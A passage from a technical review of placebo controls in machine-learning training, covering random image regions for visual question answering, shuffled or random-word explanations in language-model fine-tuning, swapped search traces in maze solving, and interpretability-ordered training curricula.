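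The regularizer adds one term to the ordinary loss:

L = BCE(P, y) + λ BCE(P, 0)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) measures how far the model's answer scores P are from their targets, which are the correct answers *y* in the first term and zero for every answer in the second. The loss gave the 48.9% mentioned earlier when applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, and 48.2% when applied to all of them. Accuracy on VQAv2 also fell less, to 62.6%, compared with 61.3% for either method with human cues.

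Shrestha and colleagues do not report results for a model given the same extra fine-tuning with only the ordinary loss, so some of the 8 or 9 points could come from the fine-tuning itself. Results for human cues combined with the regularizer would also have been informative, but they do not report those either.

### What the significance tests cover

To test whether the versions differed, Shrestha and colleagues divided the test questions into 5,000 subsets, averaged each version's accuracy on each subset over the five runs, and compared the averages using Welch's t-test. Comparisons between human, inverted and random cues gave p-values from 0.3 to 1.0. Every comparison with the baseline gave a p-value of zero.

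These tests average over the training runs first, which removes the variation between runs, so their unit of replication is the test question rather than the run. They are also not equivalence tests. By Knopov and Shvai's formula, five runs per condition give a good chance of establishing equivalence only if the equivalence margin is about twice the standard deviation between runs, and Shrestha and colleagues do not report that standard deviation.

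The cues probably did make little difference to overall accuracy, even though the published tests do not establish this. The four HINT averages span 0.2 points and the four SCR averages 0.1. If single runs had a standard deviation of one point, four five-run averages with the same true value would typically span about 0.9 points, so run-to-run variation was probably small compared with a gain of 8 points.

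Shrestha and colleagues also measured how often two versions agreed, meaning that both were right or both were wrong on the same question. Human-cued HINT agreed with the three placebo versions on 90% to 92% of questions and with the baseline on 84%. They took the high overlap as a sign that all versions work in much the same way. But the placebo versions agreed with each other on 94% to 97% of questions, so human cues did produce a slightly different model, though it was no more accurate.

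### Whether the models used the marked regions

An answer is grounded if the model based it on the relevant part of the image. To measure this, Shrestha and colleagues introduced CPIG, for "correctly predicted but improperly grounded":

CPIG = (correct answers with improper grounding) / (all correct answers)

A correct answer counts as improperly grounded when the region with the highest sensitivity is not among the three that people considered most relevant. With human cues, the share of correct answers that were improperly grounded (CPIG) was 70.2% for HINT and 80.2% for SCR. Both figures were lower than with inverted or random cues, so the human cues did improve grounding, but only about 30% and 20% of the correct answers were properly grounded.

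For HINT, the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human scores showed a similar pattern, at 0.01 for the baseline, 0.10 with human cues and about 0.05 with random ones. For SCR, the correlation was unexpectedly higher with inverted cues (0.06) than with human cues (0.03). HINT thus moved the model's sensitivities slightly towards the human cues, as intended, but this did not improve accuracy. Showing that a method moves sensitivities in this way is not enough to show that the movement caused a gain in accuracy.

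Shrestha and colleagues recommended that researchers report training accuracy along with test accuracy and called for datasets in which the relevant regions are known for every question.

### A method that fails with random regions

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) set out to design a method that would pass the random-region test. VisFIS adds four objectives to the ordinary loss. The sufficiency objective trains the model to give the correct answer when it receives only the important regions. The uncertainty objective trains it to spread probability almost evenly over all answers when it receives only the unimportant ones. The invariance objective pushes the attribution scores of unimportant regions towards zero, and the alignment objective rewards agreement between the model's attribution scores and the human ones.

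They tested it on three datasets, each with an ordinary test and one with shifted answer frequencies. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes in which the relevant objects are known exactly. GQA has photographs with questions generated from lists of the objects in each photograph. VQA-HAT has the maps people made by uncovering blurred images. Besides UpDn, they trained LXMERT, a pretrained transformer model, on CLEVR-XAI. Their significance tests resample both the training runs and the test questions, which avoids the weakness of the 2020 tests.

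| Accuracy on the shifted test (%) | Baseline | Random hiding, no cues | VisFIS, human cues | VisFIS, random cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI, UpDn | 36.8 | 39.1 | 43.8 | 33.3 |
| GQA, UpDn | 31.8 | 31.7 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| VQA-HAT, UpDn | 28.8 | 29.3 | 31.2 | 27.5 |
| CLEVR-XAI, LXMERT | 73.8 | 73.5 | 74.8 | 71.8 |

VisFIS raised accuracy on the ordinary tests as well as on the shifted test. With UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, for example, accuracy on the ordinary test rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

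With random cues as a placebo, accuracy falls below the baseline in every row. On CLEVR-XAI with UpDn, human cues therefore raise accuracy by 10.5 points over random cues but by only 7.0 over the baseline.

To find where random cues did harm, Ying and colleagues gave them to one objective at a time and used human cues for the other three. With random cues for sufficiency, shifted accuracy on CLEVR-XAI was 36.7%, about the same as the baseline. It was 39.6% with random cues for alignment and 41.9% for uncertainty. Random cues for invariance did not lower it, at 44.2%. So even within a successful method, an objective can work as well with meaningless cues as with human ones.

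A plausible explanation for the sufficiency result is that the random cues stayed fixed, so the same regions of an image were hidden throughout training. If the decisive object is in one of those regions, the model can give the required answer only by memorising it or by guessing from the question, which the method is supposed to prevent. Random hiding without cues, shown in the second column of the table, is a fairer placebo because it hides a new selection of regions each time. It reproduced about a third of VisFIS's gain on CLEVR-XAI with UpDn, and none on GQA.

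HINT and SCR did not significantly improve on the baseline in these experiments, so there was no gain to explain. On CLEVR-XAI, for example, HINT reached 38.0% and SCR 37.3%, against 36.8% for the baseline. Tuning may be part of the reason. Ying and colleagues chose settings on data with the same answer frequencies as the training set, which works against any method that raises accuracy on shifted data by lowering it on unshifted data. They chose a weight of 0.001 for the HINT loss in UpDn, whereas Shrestha and colleagues had used 2. The two implementations may scale the loss differently, but a weaker penalty would disturb the model less.

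### Agreement with people and faithfulness

The usual explanation for why these methods improve accuracy is that they make the model's reasons more like human reasons. Ying and colleagues examined this with about 4 million predictions from their CLEVR-XAI models. For each prediction, they measured plausibility as the rank correlation between the model's attribution scores and the human ones. They measured faithfulness by how the model's confidence changed when they kept only the regions with the highest attribution scores, or removed them.

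Among the most faithful explanations, the estimated chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among the least faithful explanations, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy. This makes sense, since an explanation that misdescribes the model can match human opinion without indicating anything about how the model reached its answer.

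The relationship is a correlation, and other factors could contribute to it. For example, an image with one prominent object could make both a correct answer and a matching explanation more likely. The averages are also evidence against the simple account that more agreement leads to more accuracy. Across models, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19. VisFIS had the highest accuracy of the CLEVR-XAI models but lower average plausibility than the baseline (0.23 versus 0.29). Ying and colleagues suggest that accuracy improves when the faithful explanations specifically are more plausible.

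They also tried to predict accuracy on shifted data from measures of correct reasoning, such as accuracy when only the important regions are visible. Ordinary test accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on shifted data, and adding these measures did not improve the prediction. A model that handles important and unimportant regions well therefore still needs to be tested on shifted data.

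### Missing objects in the training data

A placebo can match the real explanation either because the real explanation's content is useless for the task or because errors have made it nearly as uninformative as the placebo. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found serious errors of this kind. The human cues refer to places in the image, but the model receives only the detector's descriptions, and the detector misses some objects and misidentifies others. If it describes a cow as a horse, a cue meant to direct the model to the cow leads it to the description of a horse.

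In the GQA experiments, only 30% of the training questions came with all the relevant visual information. The usual method of transferring cues to detected regions made this problem worse because it marks any region that overlaps enough with the right location. It marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, compared with 2.6 for matching on both content and location.

Reich and Schultz corrected both problems. They described each object by its name, attributes and position so they could check its content. They also added or repaired the missing objects in the training data. At test time, the models still received the detector's uncorrected output. They reported results separately for test questions whose relevant objects the detector had found and described correctly. For these questions in the shifted test, the table gives the gain over an UpDn model trained on the same descriptions without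 cues. AttAlign is a simpler method that aligns UpDn's attention weights with the cues.

| Gain from cues (percentage points) | Uncorrected objects, loose cues | Corrected objects, loose cues | Corrected objects, exact cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +1.7 | +3.9 | +6.3 |
| AttAlign | −0.7 | +1.5 | +3.6 |
| HINT | −1.1 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| SCR | +0.2 | +1.4 | +1.8 |

Correcting the objects raised the no-cue model's score from 55.9% to 62.5%, so better data accounted for more of the overall improvement than the cues did. But the cues also helped more with the corrected objects, which suggests that earlier experiments had underestimated these methods.

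Reich and Schultz report no random-cue condition, so their corrected results lack the usual comparison for separating the effect of the cues' content from that of regularization. The loose cues can partly substitute for random ones, because more than half of the objects they mark are irrelevant. Replacing them with exact cues added 2.4 points for VisFIS and 2.2 for AttAlign, which suggests that the content matters. The comparison is imperfect because loose cues are graded scores and exact cues are all or nothing. The change also added only 0.7 points for HINT and 0.4 for SCR, and Reich and Schultz give a single figure for each GQA condition, with no measure of variation between runs.

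The two older methods, HINT and SCR, were less effective with LXMERT. With corrected objects and exact cues, HINT scored 2.2 points below the model without cues. SCR scored 70.0% with either loose or exact cues, against 69.9% without any. VisFIS improved on the same baseline by 2.8 points. On VQA-HAT, the corrections did not consistently help any method. The image annotations available for VQA-HAT name only 80 kinds of object, compared with 1,702 in GQA, and its questions often require common sense as well as finding an object.

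The random-region result therefore counts against HINT and SCR as Shrestha and colleagues trained them, on the annotated part of VQA-CPv2. Marked regions can still help training, since VisFIS gained from them on three datasets and more accurate cues produced larger gains on GQA. However, these later results do not support the original claims for HINT and SCR, because nobody in this exchange showed that the human cues gave either method a sizeable gain.

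Models can also answer the benchmark's questions correctly without good grounding. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) checked whether models need the relevant objects to succeed on shifted tests. Of the VQA-CPv2 questions that have human maps, UpDn answered 14% correctly with good grounding and 36% correctly without it. A higher score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of better grounding, whether or not the study includes a placebo.

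The proposed GQA-AUG test changes the description of the relevant object, for example from a cat to a dog, but keeps the question the same. The UpDn model gave correct but ungrounded answers to fewer than 4% of these questions. Its accuracy was 16%, and rose to 64% after training on corrected objects. A random-cue comparison would be more informative on such a test, because weakening a model's preference for common answers would not by itself raise its score.

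### Random regions in current models

UpDn and LXMERT are small by current standards, but researchers still train today's vision-language models, which are large language models that also accept images, to attend where people look. In *Gaze-VLM*, Pani and Yang (2025) add a loss that pulls a model's attention towards recorded eye movements while it learns to describe first-person video. Scores rose by up to 11% for predicting what the person would do next and by about 7% for describing the current activity. Their main comparison, with a model trained without gaze data, cannot separate the effect of the information in the gaze from the regularizing effect of the added loss.

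Some recent work adds noise to the cues without replacing them. *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) rewards a model during training for locating relevant regions, using boxes drawn by another model. Shifting the boxes by random amounts of around 5% lowered performance by 0.63 points on average. A box moved that little still covers most of the right object, so the experiment measures tolerance to small errors but doesn't show how much of the gain random boxes would produce.

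A proper training placebo comes from robotics. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Prompts*, recorded where human operators looked while steering a robot, and drew a crosshair at that point on the robot's camera images during fine-tuning. When the robot later worked alone, a small predictor placed the crosshair. On the task of catching a rolling ball, they fine-tuned a separate model for each kind of crosshair and ran 50 trials with each:

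| Crosshair | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Random position | 10% |
| Current position of the ball | 12% |
| Calculated future position of the ball | 38% |
| Predicted human gaze | 52% |

The random crosshair reproduced none of the gain, so where the crosshair was placed mattered. Most of the useful information was apparently about where the ball was going, since a simple calculation of its path reproduced 63% of the gain without any human gaze. The advantage of gaze over that calculation is uncertain because the 95% intervals for the two success rates overlap, and they describe variation between trials, not between training runs.

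Unlike in the 2020 experiment, the crosshair is still present when the robot acts, so it can help as an input as well as through training. Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects on a bowl-stacking task. The robot succeeded 38% of the time without the gaze crosshair, 72% with it, and 58% when they removed it only after training. Training with the crosshair therefore accounts for 20 of the 34 points gained, and a regularization effect could explain only that part. They tested the random crosshair on the ball task rather than on bowl stacking, so that test does not show what produced the 20 points.

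Other current models can choose their own regions by requesting an enlarged crop of the image before answering. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested two Qwen models at 21 points during such training, with and without the cropping tool. Most of the improvement also appeared without the tool. Training reduced the cases in which a crop spoiled an answer the model would otherwise have got right, but it did little to help crops correct wrong answers. Testing only with the tool available would have made much of this general improvement look like better use of the image.

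In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a placebo at test time, replacing every crop a model requested with a random one of the same shape. Thyme, one of six models they tested, scored 80.2% on a test of fine visual detail when it answered directly, 83.2% with the crops it requested and 82.2% with random crops. Random crops therefore produced 67% of the gain, which is the placebo share. On the other four benchmarks the share ranged from 76% to 123%, but these figures are imprecise because the gains were only 2.5 to 6.3 points. DeepEyes gained almost nothing from cropping, and random crops made little difference to its scores.

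With random crops, Mini-o3's accuracy on the same test fell from 87.8% to 23.6%, compared with 82.3% without cropping. Its written reasoning often included a remark that the crop did not match the request. It then requested more crops, and in 85% of cases it reached the limit on requests. When Wang and colleagues forced the models to answer at the limit, accuracy recovered only partly. The drop therefore reflects both the loss of useful visual information and the model's reaction to a tool that seems broken. In *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026), random boxes supplied as input likewise lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score below its score without boxes, but they had a much smaller effect on a version trained to find relevant regions.

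A random region can also contain the relevant object by chance, which can make it seem that merely having a cropping tool helps. *VisualNeedle* (2026) tests models on finding small details in crowded scenes. GPT-5.4 answered 14.3% of the questions correctly without the cropping tool and 23.7% with random crops. The gain came from crops that happened to show the target, since accuracy fell to 10.3% when the random crops excluded it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16.3%, 25.7% and 13.3% in the same three conditions.

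## Shuffled and random text explanations in language-model fine-tuning

Researchers can test written explanations the same way as marked image regions, by substituting text that lacks the relevant content and retraining the model. In some experiments, the substitutes reproduce almost all of the gain from the original explanations, and in others about a fifth of it. In a few, they leave the model less accurate than it would be with no explanation.

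### What an added explanation changes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In ordinary fine-tuning for classification, it learns to produce a label y for an input x. Explanation-augmented fine-tuning trains it to produce an explanation e as well. If the explanation has m tokens and follows a one-token label, the usual loss is an average over all the tokens:

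L = −[log p(y | x) + Σⱼ log p(eⱼ | x, y, e₁ … eⱼ₋₁)] / (m + 1)

The label's share of this average is 1/(m + 1), or about 1% for an explanation of 100 tokens. A smaller share can regularize training by keeping the model from memorizing the labels, but it can also leave the label poorly learned. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* that the extra objective makes the task harder for smaller models. When the training data had no misleading feature, explanations lowered accuracy by an average of 13.2 points for the smallest GPT-3 model and 1.75 points for the largest.

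Explanations also contain words associated with particular labels. Explanations of low ratings for a chatbot's style, for example, might often contain "robotic" or "repetitive". A model that learns to predict such words from the conversation learns something about the rating, even if the words are shuffled.

The position of the explanation also matters. If it comes before the label, the model has to write its own explanation at test time before answering, which gives it extra computation but can also lead it to a wrong answer. If the explanation comes after the label, the model answers before it would write one, so any gain must have come from training.

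### Random words in place of reasons

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Shah and colleagues trained Mistral-7B models to rate conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and relevance to the topic. They trained models separately on six collections: Chatbot Arena, the preferred replies from HH-RLHF (a collection about helpfulness and harmlessness), the rejected replies from HH-RLHF, questions about Amazon products, questions about text passages (CoQA) and film dialogue. They used 10,000 conversations from each collection for training and 5,000 for testing. The correct rating was the average of 12 ratings, four from each of the three language models that also wrote the explanations.

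The test loss improved in all 18 combinations. The mean squared error of the ratings after one epoch fell in 17 of them and stayed at 0.0211 in the other, naturalness on CoQA. Models trained with explanations usually also did better on collections they had not trained on. For naturalness, the paper mentions one exception, but its results contain three.

Some findings suggest the model did not need a detailed argument. Explanations of why a rating was right worked about as well as explanations of how confident the rater was. Cutting the explanations to their first 25 to 50 words kept most of the benefit, perhaps because they tended to open with the verdict.

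For the random-word test, Shah and colleagues combined equal numbers of conversations from the six collections and trained for one epoch on naturalness. They drew the substitute words from a dictionary, from all the real explanations, or only from explanations of conversations with the same rating. For the last two sources, they also tested a version in which they chose words in proportion to their frequency. The table averages the error over the six test sets and a seventh set that experts rated.

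| Text added to the rating | Mean squared error | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 | 0% |
| Dictionary words | 0.0168 | 21% |
| Words from all explanations | 0.0154 | 45% |
| Words from all explanations, by frequency | 0.0160 | 35% |
| Words from explanations of the same rating | 0.0150 | 53% |
| Words from explanations of the same rating, by frequency | 0.0159 | 37% |
| Real explanations | 0.0124 | 100% |

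Dictionary words account for about a fifth of the gain, although they gave no benefit on Chatbot Arena, CoQA or film dialogue. Drawing the words from the explanations' own vocabulary more than doubles that share, and matching them to the rating adds a little more. The remaining 47% depends on something that random words lack, such as grammar, reasoning or a connection to the particular conversation.

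These averages conceal large differences between test sets. The next table uses words from all explanations as the placebo.

| Test set | No explanation | Random words | Real explanation | Placebo share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-rated | 0.0175 | 0.0118 | 0.0117 | 98% |
| HH-RLHF, preferred | 0.0160 | 0.0130 | 0.0113 | 64% |
| HH-RLHF, rejected | 0.0179 | 0.0150 | 0.0118 | 48% |
| Amazon questions | 0.0169 | 0.0148 | 0.0117 | 40% |
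| Chatbot Arena | 0.0184 | 0.0170 | 0.0126 | 24% |
| Film dialogue | 0.0192 | 0.0181 | 0.0138 | 20% |
| CoQA | 0.0194 | 0.0184 | 0.0139 | 18% |

The content of the explanations seems to account for most of the gain on CoQA, but results on the expert-rated set alone would suggest that it was irrelevant. The source of the ratings may explain part of this difference. On the other six sets, the correct ratings come from the same language models that wrote the explanations, so learning how those models judge helps predict them. It helps less with predicting human ratings. The expert-rated set also includes only conversations on which two annotators agreed completely, and these may be easier to rate. Having experts rate some of the Chatbot Arena conversations would help to separate the effect of the ratings' source from that of easier conversations.

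The 98% figure is also fragile. On the expert-rated set, choosing the same words by frequency raised the error from 0.0118 to 0.0141 and lowered the placebo share to 59%. On four of the other six sets, the same change moved the error by no more than 0.0002. The expert-rated set has only 500 conversations, and Shah and colleagues give one figure per condition, with no measure of variation between training runs.

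They rank words matched to the rating above words from all explanations. The matched words did better on average and on six of the seven test sets, but worse on the expert-rated set (0.0125 against 0.0118). Without repeated runs, it isn't clear whether the exception is just noise.

Another missing control is a label-only model with a comparably small weight on the label. Substitutes of the same length as the real explanations reduce the label's weight equally, so the missing control doesn't affect the comparison between them. But without it, it is unclear why random words help. Shah and colleagues suggest that the words act as noise, which makes overfitting less likely. The label-only models often began to overfit after the first epoch, so a smaller step size or a lower label weight might have produced some of the same benefit without any added text.

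Swapping whole explanations between conversations with the same rating would also help, because it would keep the grammar and style while testing whether the remaining 47% depends on the explanation fitting the conversation. The random-word results cover only naturalness. For comprehensiveness, real explanations lowered the combined model's error on the expert-rated set only from 0.0151 to 0.0147, so there was almost no gain to break down.

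Shah and colleagues also found that models trained with explanations were less certain of the next token in the later layers than models trained without them, and usually more certain in the final layer. They interpret this as more thorough deliberation. They made only this comparison, however, and models trained on random words might show the same pattern.

### Scrambled words and the position of the explanation

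Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, scrambled the order of the words in each explanation. They trained three small models, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, on three sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions, with explanations written by a larger model. Average accuracy over the nine model-dataset combinations was 64.9% without explanations.

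| Average accuracy | Explanation before the answer | Explanation after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original word order | 69.9% | 73.2% |
| Scrambled word order | 32.7% | 72.0% |

Scrambled explanations placed after the answer reproduced 86% of the gain on average, with a range of 63% to 99%. Explanations also worked better after the answer than before it, so the student models did not need to reason at test time to benefit.

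Scrambling the explanation greatly reduced accuracy when it came before the answer. On QuaRel, which has two options per question, the three models scored between 21% and 45%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the models were probably failing to give usable answers. Wadhwa and colleagues saw a similar problem when they masked most of the words before the answer, as the models often wrote mask symbols until they reached the output length limit. A placebo in this position therefore tests both the content of the explanation and the model's ability to finish its output.

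Scrambled explanations still carry information, because they contain words chosen for the particular question. To remove that information, Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each explanation with the 15 words closest in meaning to the answer. Average accuracy was 64.8%, the same as without explanations. Extra text related to the label did not raise average accuracy here, unlike in the naturalness ratings, where even dictionary words had some effect.

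Meaningless filler tokens before the answer helped GPT-2 somewhat. The benefit levelled off at about 11 tokens, then declined, and never exceeded that of real explanations.

The choice of words mattered more than their number. Wadhwa and colleagues used integrated gradients, a feature-attribution method, to select the 15 tokens in each explanation that mattered most to a fine-tuned GPT-2's answer. Training on these tokens after the answer gave an average accuracy of 74.2%, slightly above the 73.2% for full explanations, which averaged about 36 tokens. On QuaRel, words that people selected helped less. The natural placebo for the attribution method would be 15 tokens chosen at random from the same explanations. The masking experiment comes close to this, and its students still beat the baseline with up to about 60% of the words masked at random. The selected tokens' good result is therefore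 only weak evidence that the attribution scores were accurate.

The 2023 paper *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* tests explanations as inputs instead of outputs. The task is to identify how two things mentioned in a sentence are related. The paper reports that randomly perturbed text performed competitively with human explanations, and that adding the perturbed text to human explanations brought no further benefit. The second result suggests that both kinds of text helped in the same way.

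### Reasons that belong to another example

Ludan and colleagues swapped whole explanations between examples with the same label, as part of a study of whether explanations protect a model from a misleading feature. In their 1,000 training examples, a feature such as sentence length always went with one label, but in the test data the two were unrelated. GPT-3 had to write an explanation before each answer. The table shows GPT-3's accuracy, averaged over three misleading features, on a fact-checking task (CREAK) and a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI).

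| Task | No explanation | Exchanged | Real | Placebo share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 68.1% | 72.6% | 79.7% | 39% |
| e-SNLI | 75.4% | 76.6% | 84.3% | 13% |

The placebo share across both tasks is 28%. Relevant explanations clearly did better, but the 28% is also uncertain because the paper gives two accuracies for the model without explanations on one e-SNLI feature, verbs in the present tense. The accuracy is 85.8% in this comparison and 76.0% in the paper's main results. Using 76.0% raises the overall share to about 38%.

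When the training data had no misleading feature, shuffled explanations outperformed real ones by 1.2 points on CREAK and 0.8 on e-SNLI. The content of real explanations helped when it could direct the model away from a misleading feature, and it had less to correct when the data contained none.

Ludan and colleagues suggest that even irrelevant explanations distract the model from the misleading feature. On CREAK, the average correlation between the model's predictions and this feature is 0.57 without explanations, 0.25 with real ones and 0.12 with exchanged ones. The last figure understates the model's reliance on the feature because one of the three correlations behind it is −0.43, which means that the model relied on the feature in the opposite direction. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.40 for exchanged explanations, between the other two conditions, which agrees with the accuracies.

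Explanations written by GPT-3, which was given ten human examples and the correct labels, also improved performance, by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations. *Show Me How It's Done* similarly found that larger models gained nearly as much from any form of explanation, whatever its length, while smaller models benefited more from detailed ones.

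Exchanging explanations has a much smaller cost in the maze experiments by Valmeekam, mentioned earlier for its unrelated reasoning steps. The models learned to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid after writing a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the distance already travelled to cell n and h is an estimate of the distance still to go. The trace lists the cells that the algorithm considers, with both distances. A computer program can check every step, which is impossible for reasoning in ordinary language.

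Each model was trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. For the placebo, Valmeekam gave each maze the trace from a different maze but kept its own correct path. The table shows how often each model found a valid path in four types of maze. The training mazes were all of the first type.

| Type of maze | Path only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
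| Kruskal | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Depth-first | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Cave-like | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The placebo share is between 97% and 105% for the first three types. A second pair of models, trained on more open mazes, differed more. On cave-like mazes, the model trained on swapped traces solved 95.4%, while the one trained on correct traces solved 62.1%. Fine-tuning an existing 8-billion-parameter model gave largely consistent results.

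As the proportion of swapped traces increased, accuracy fell and then recovered. *Position* (2025), from the same research group, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than meaning. This fits the U-shaped result, because a mixture of matching and unrelated traces gives the model no single rule to learn.

The experiment shows that a trace can help without matching its problem, but it doesn't show that any text would help. The swapped traces still contain plenty of information about mazes in general, such as how coordinates and distances change from one cell to the next. They also add a lot of text, since traces can run to thousands of tokens, while the path-only model saw the same mazes with far fewer tokens to predict. Training on random tokens of the same length would show how much of the gain came from the amount of text and how much from its regular structure.

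The model trained on swapped traces remained more accurate than the one trained on correct traces after further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths. Its accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, while the other model's rose from 79.9% to 89.6%.

Researchers can make a similar comparison without training by adding explanations to a few solved examples in a prompt. The model's weights don't change, so a training effect is impossible. A placebo is still necessary because extra text can change how the model interprets the task. In 2022, Lampinen and colleagues used matched non-explanations as the placebo. Ludan and colleagues cite the Lampinen group's finding that explanations selected by hand for quality helped substantially more than unselected ones.

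*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) replaced explanations in prompts with ones from other examples in the same dataset. Accuracy fell only slightly in some cases and rose slightly on a sarcasm task (SNARKS), but it fell considerably in other cases, including e-SNLI. Explanations from a different dataset consistently did worse than explanations selected for faithfulness, although the models kept some of their accuracy. The effect of irrelevant explanations on accuracy thus varies between tasks even when no weights change.

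### Randomly chosen memories

A random control can also contain useful information, as in a reinforcement-learning experiment from *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* (Blakeman and Mareschal, 2022). The agents combined a neural network with a store of memories for situations where the network's estimates were poor. After training, the best agent performed the task again while the researchers recorded the memories it used, along with the action taken and the expected reward. The explanation was a short list of the memories that had contributed more than half of the agent's estimate. New agents received this list at the start of their training.

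The "shuffled" control was a random selection of the same number of memories from the same run. In two small grid worlds, where the agent had to reach a goal and avoid penalties, new agents with the real explanation learned to solve the task in about 250 attempts. Agents with the random selection did only slightly worse, but still much better than agents with no explanation. In the mountain-car task, where an agent must build up momentum to drive out of a valley, agents with the random selection did substantially worse than those with the real explanation.

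Blakeman and Mareschal attribute the difference to the size of the tasks. A few random memories can cover much of a small grid, but position and speed vary continuously in the mountain-car task, so a random selection can easily miss the important moments. Because every randomly chosen memory came from a successful agent, the control tests how memories are chosen, not whether having them helps. A placebo without useful information would pair the same situations with random actions and rewards.

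The comparison with agents that received no explanation is also flawed because the memories came from the best of 12 agents in the grid worlds and the best of 50 in the mountain-car task, so the new agents benefited from a search over many training runs. In the mountain-car task, the best agents with and without explanations reached similar scores, and the explanation mostly made a good result more likely.

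### Why the placebo share varies

The placebo share depends heavily on how weak the baseline is. The path-only maze model solved only 10% of mazes, which left room for almost any structured text to help. Ludan and colleagues' models relied on a misleading feature, a more specific fault that an explanation about something else did little to correct. Because the placebo share depends on the explanation, the baseline and the test together, a share from one task is a poor guide to another.

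The choice of placebo matters just as much. In the experiments by Wadhwa and colleagues, when the text came after the answer, the share was 86% for scrambled explanations and about zero for words related to the answer. These figures are compatible because they show that word order matters little and the particular words matter a lot. Evaluations should therefore use several placebos that remove different kinds of content, as Shah and colleagues did, and report each test set separately.

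The explanations in these fine-tuning experiments justify labels, so even a large effect of their content is evidence only that they carry information about the task. Ludan and colleagues do not claim that their human-written explanations are faithful to any model. The explanations that come closest to giving insight into a model are the tokens that an attribution method selected by examining a fine-tuned GPT-2. But these tokens also worked well for Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, so they evidently carried information about the questions that was useful to other models.

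Learning to write good explanations does not make them faithful either. Valmeekam's model trained on correct traces often found a valid path after writing an invalid trace. In a separate test on mazes harder than those in training, only 52% of its correct paths in the hardest group came with a valid trace. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model trained on more open mazes from 56% to 89% on mazes of that type, while the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81% to 43%.

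## Ordering the training data by an interpretability score

Ordering the training data by an interpretability score can change how a model trains, even though the texts and correct answers stay the same. A placebo is easy to make, because any other order can serve as one. But sorting changes more than the sequence, and most published curricula differ from their random baseline in several ways at once.

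### From influence scores to a curriculum

The gradient-similarity score introduced earlier compares one training example with one prediction. Averaging it over the training set D, as Schoenegger and colleagues did, amounts to comparing the example's gradient with the average gradient:

φₜ(z, D) = ∇ℓ(wₜ, z) · (1/|D|) Σ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′)

The sum runs over every example z′ in D. They also scaled all gradients to the same length, because the unscaled score was biased against long documents.

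Suppose a model has only two weights and three training examples, with scaled gradients A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (−0.6, 0.8). Their average is about (0.40, 0.47). Multiplying each gradient by this average, position by position, and adding the results gives scores of 0.40 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.13 for C. B is the most typical example, so a training step on B helps the whole set most, while C is the outlier. An ascending curriculum presents the examples in the order C, A, B, and a descending one in the order B, A, C.

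In the real procedure, the researchers first train a model in random order for ten epochs and save a copy after each. They score every document with each copy, then train a new model from scratch. In each epoch, the new model receives the documents sorted by their scores from the first model's copy for that epoch. Any gain therefore appears in a different model from the one the scores describe. If a gain depended on the scores, it would show that they capture how models of this kind learn from this text, not just something about one particular model.

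### What changes along with the order

During training, the program averages the gradients of a group of examples, called a batch, before each adjustment of the weights. Sorting the data can change which examples share a batch, along with four other things:

| What a curriculum can change | Control |
|---|---|
| Which examples the model sees | The same subset in shuffled order |
| How often it sees each one | Equal exposure under every order |
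| Which examples come early and which late | The reversed order |
| Which examples share a batch | Batches grouped by an arbitrary feature |
| How fast the pool of available data grows | A random curriculum, with the same growth but examples in random order |

A curriculum can show the model some examples far more often than others, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a curriculum spends the first 80% of training on the easiest fifth of the data and the last 20% on all of it. If the run is as long as 100 ordinary epochs, the model sees each easy example about 420 times and every other example about 20 times, compared with 100 times each under ordinary training. Comparing the two runs therefore tests the effect of heavy repetition as much as the effect of starting with easy examples.

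Reversing the order keeps the same neighbours together, so the make-up of the batches cannot explain a difference between the two directions. But it also changes which examples come last, and a model may partly forget earlier material. Training programs also often shrink the step size as they go, so later examples change the weights less. *Beyond Random Sampling* avoided this by keeping the step size constant.

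### The random curriculum

The control for a growing data pool comes from *When Do Curricula Work?*, in which Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. They ranked images by how consistently models labelled them correctly without having trained on them. A pacing function set the number of images available at each point in training, starting with a fraction of the data and growing towards the full set. They combined 180 pacing functions with three orders: easiest first, hardest first and random. If easiest-first training beats ordinary training but does no better than the random curriculum, the gain came from the growing pool.

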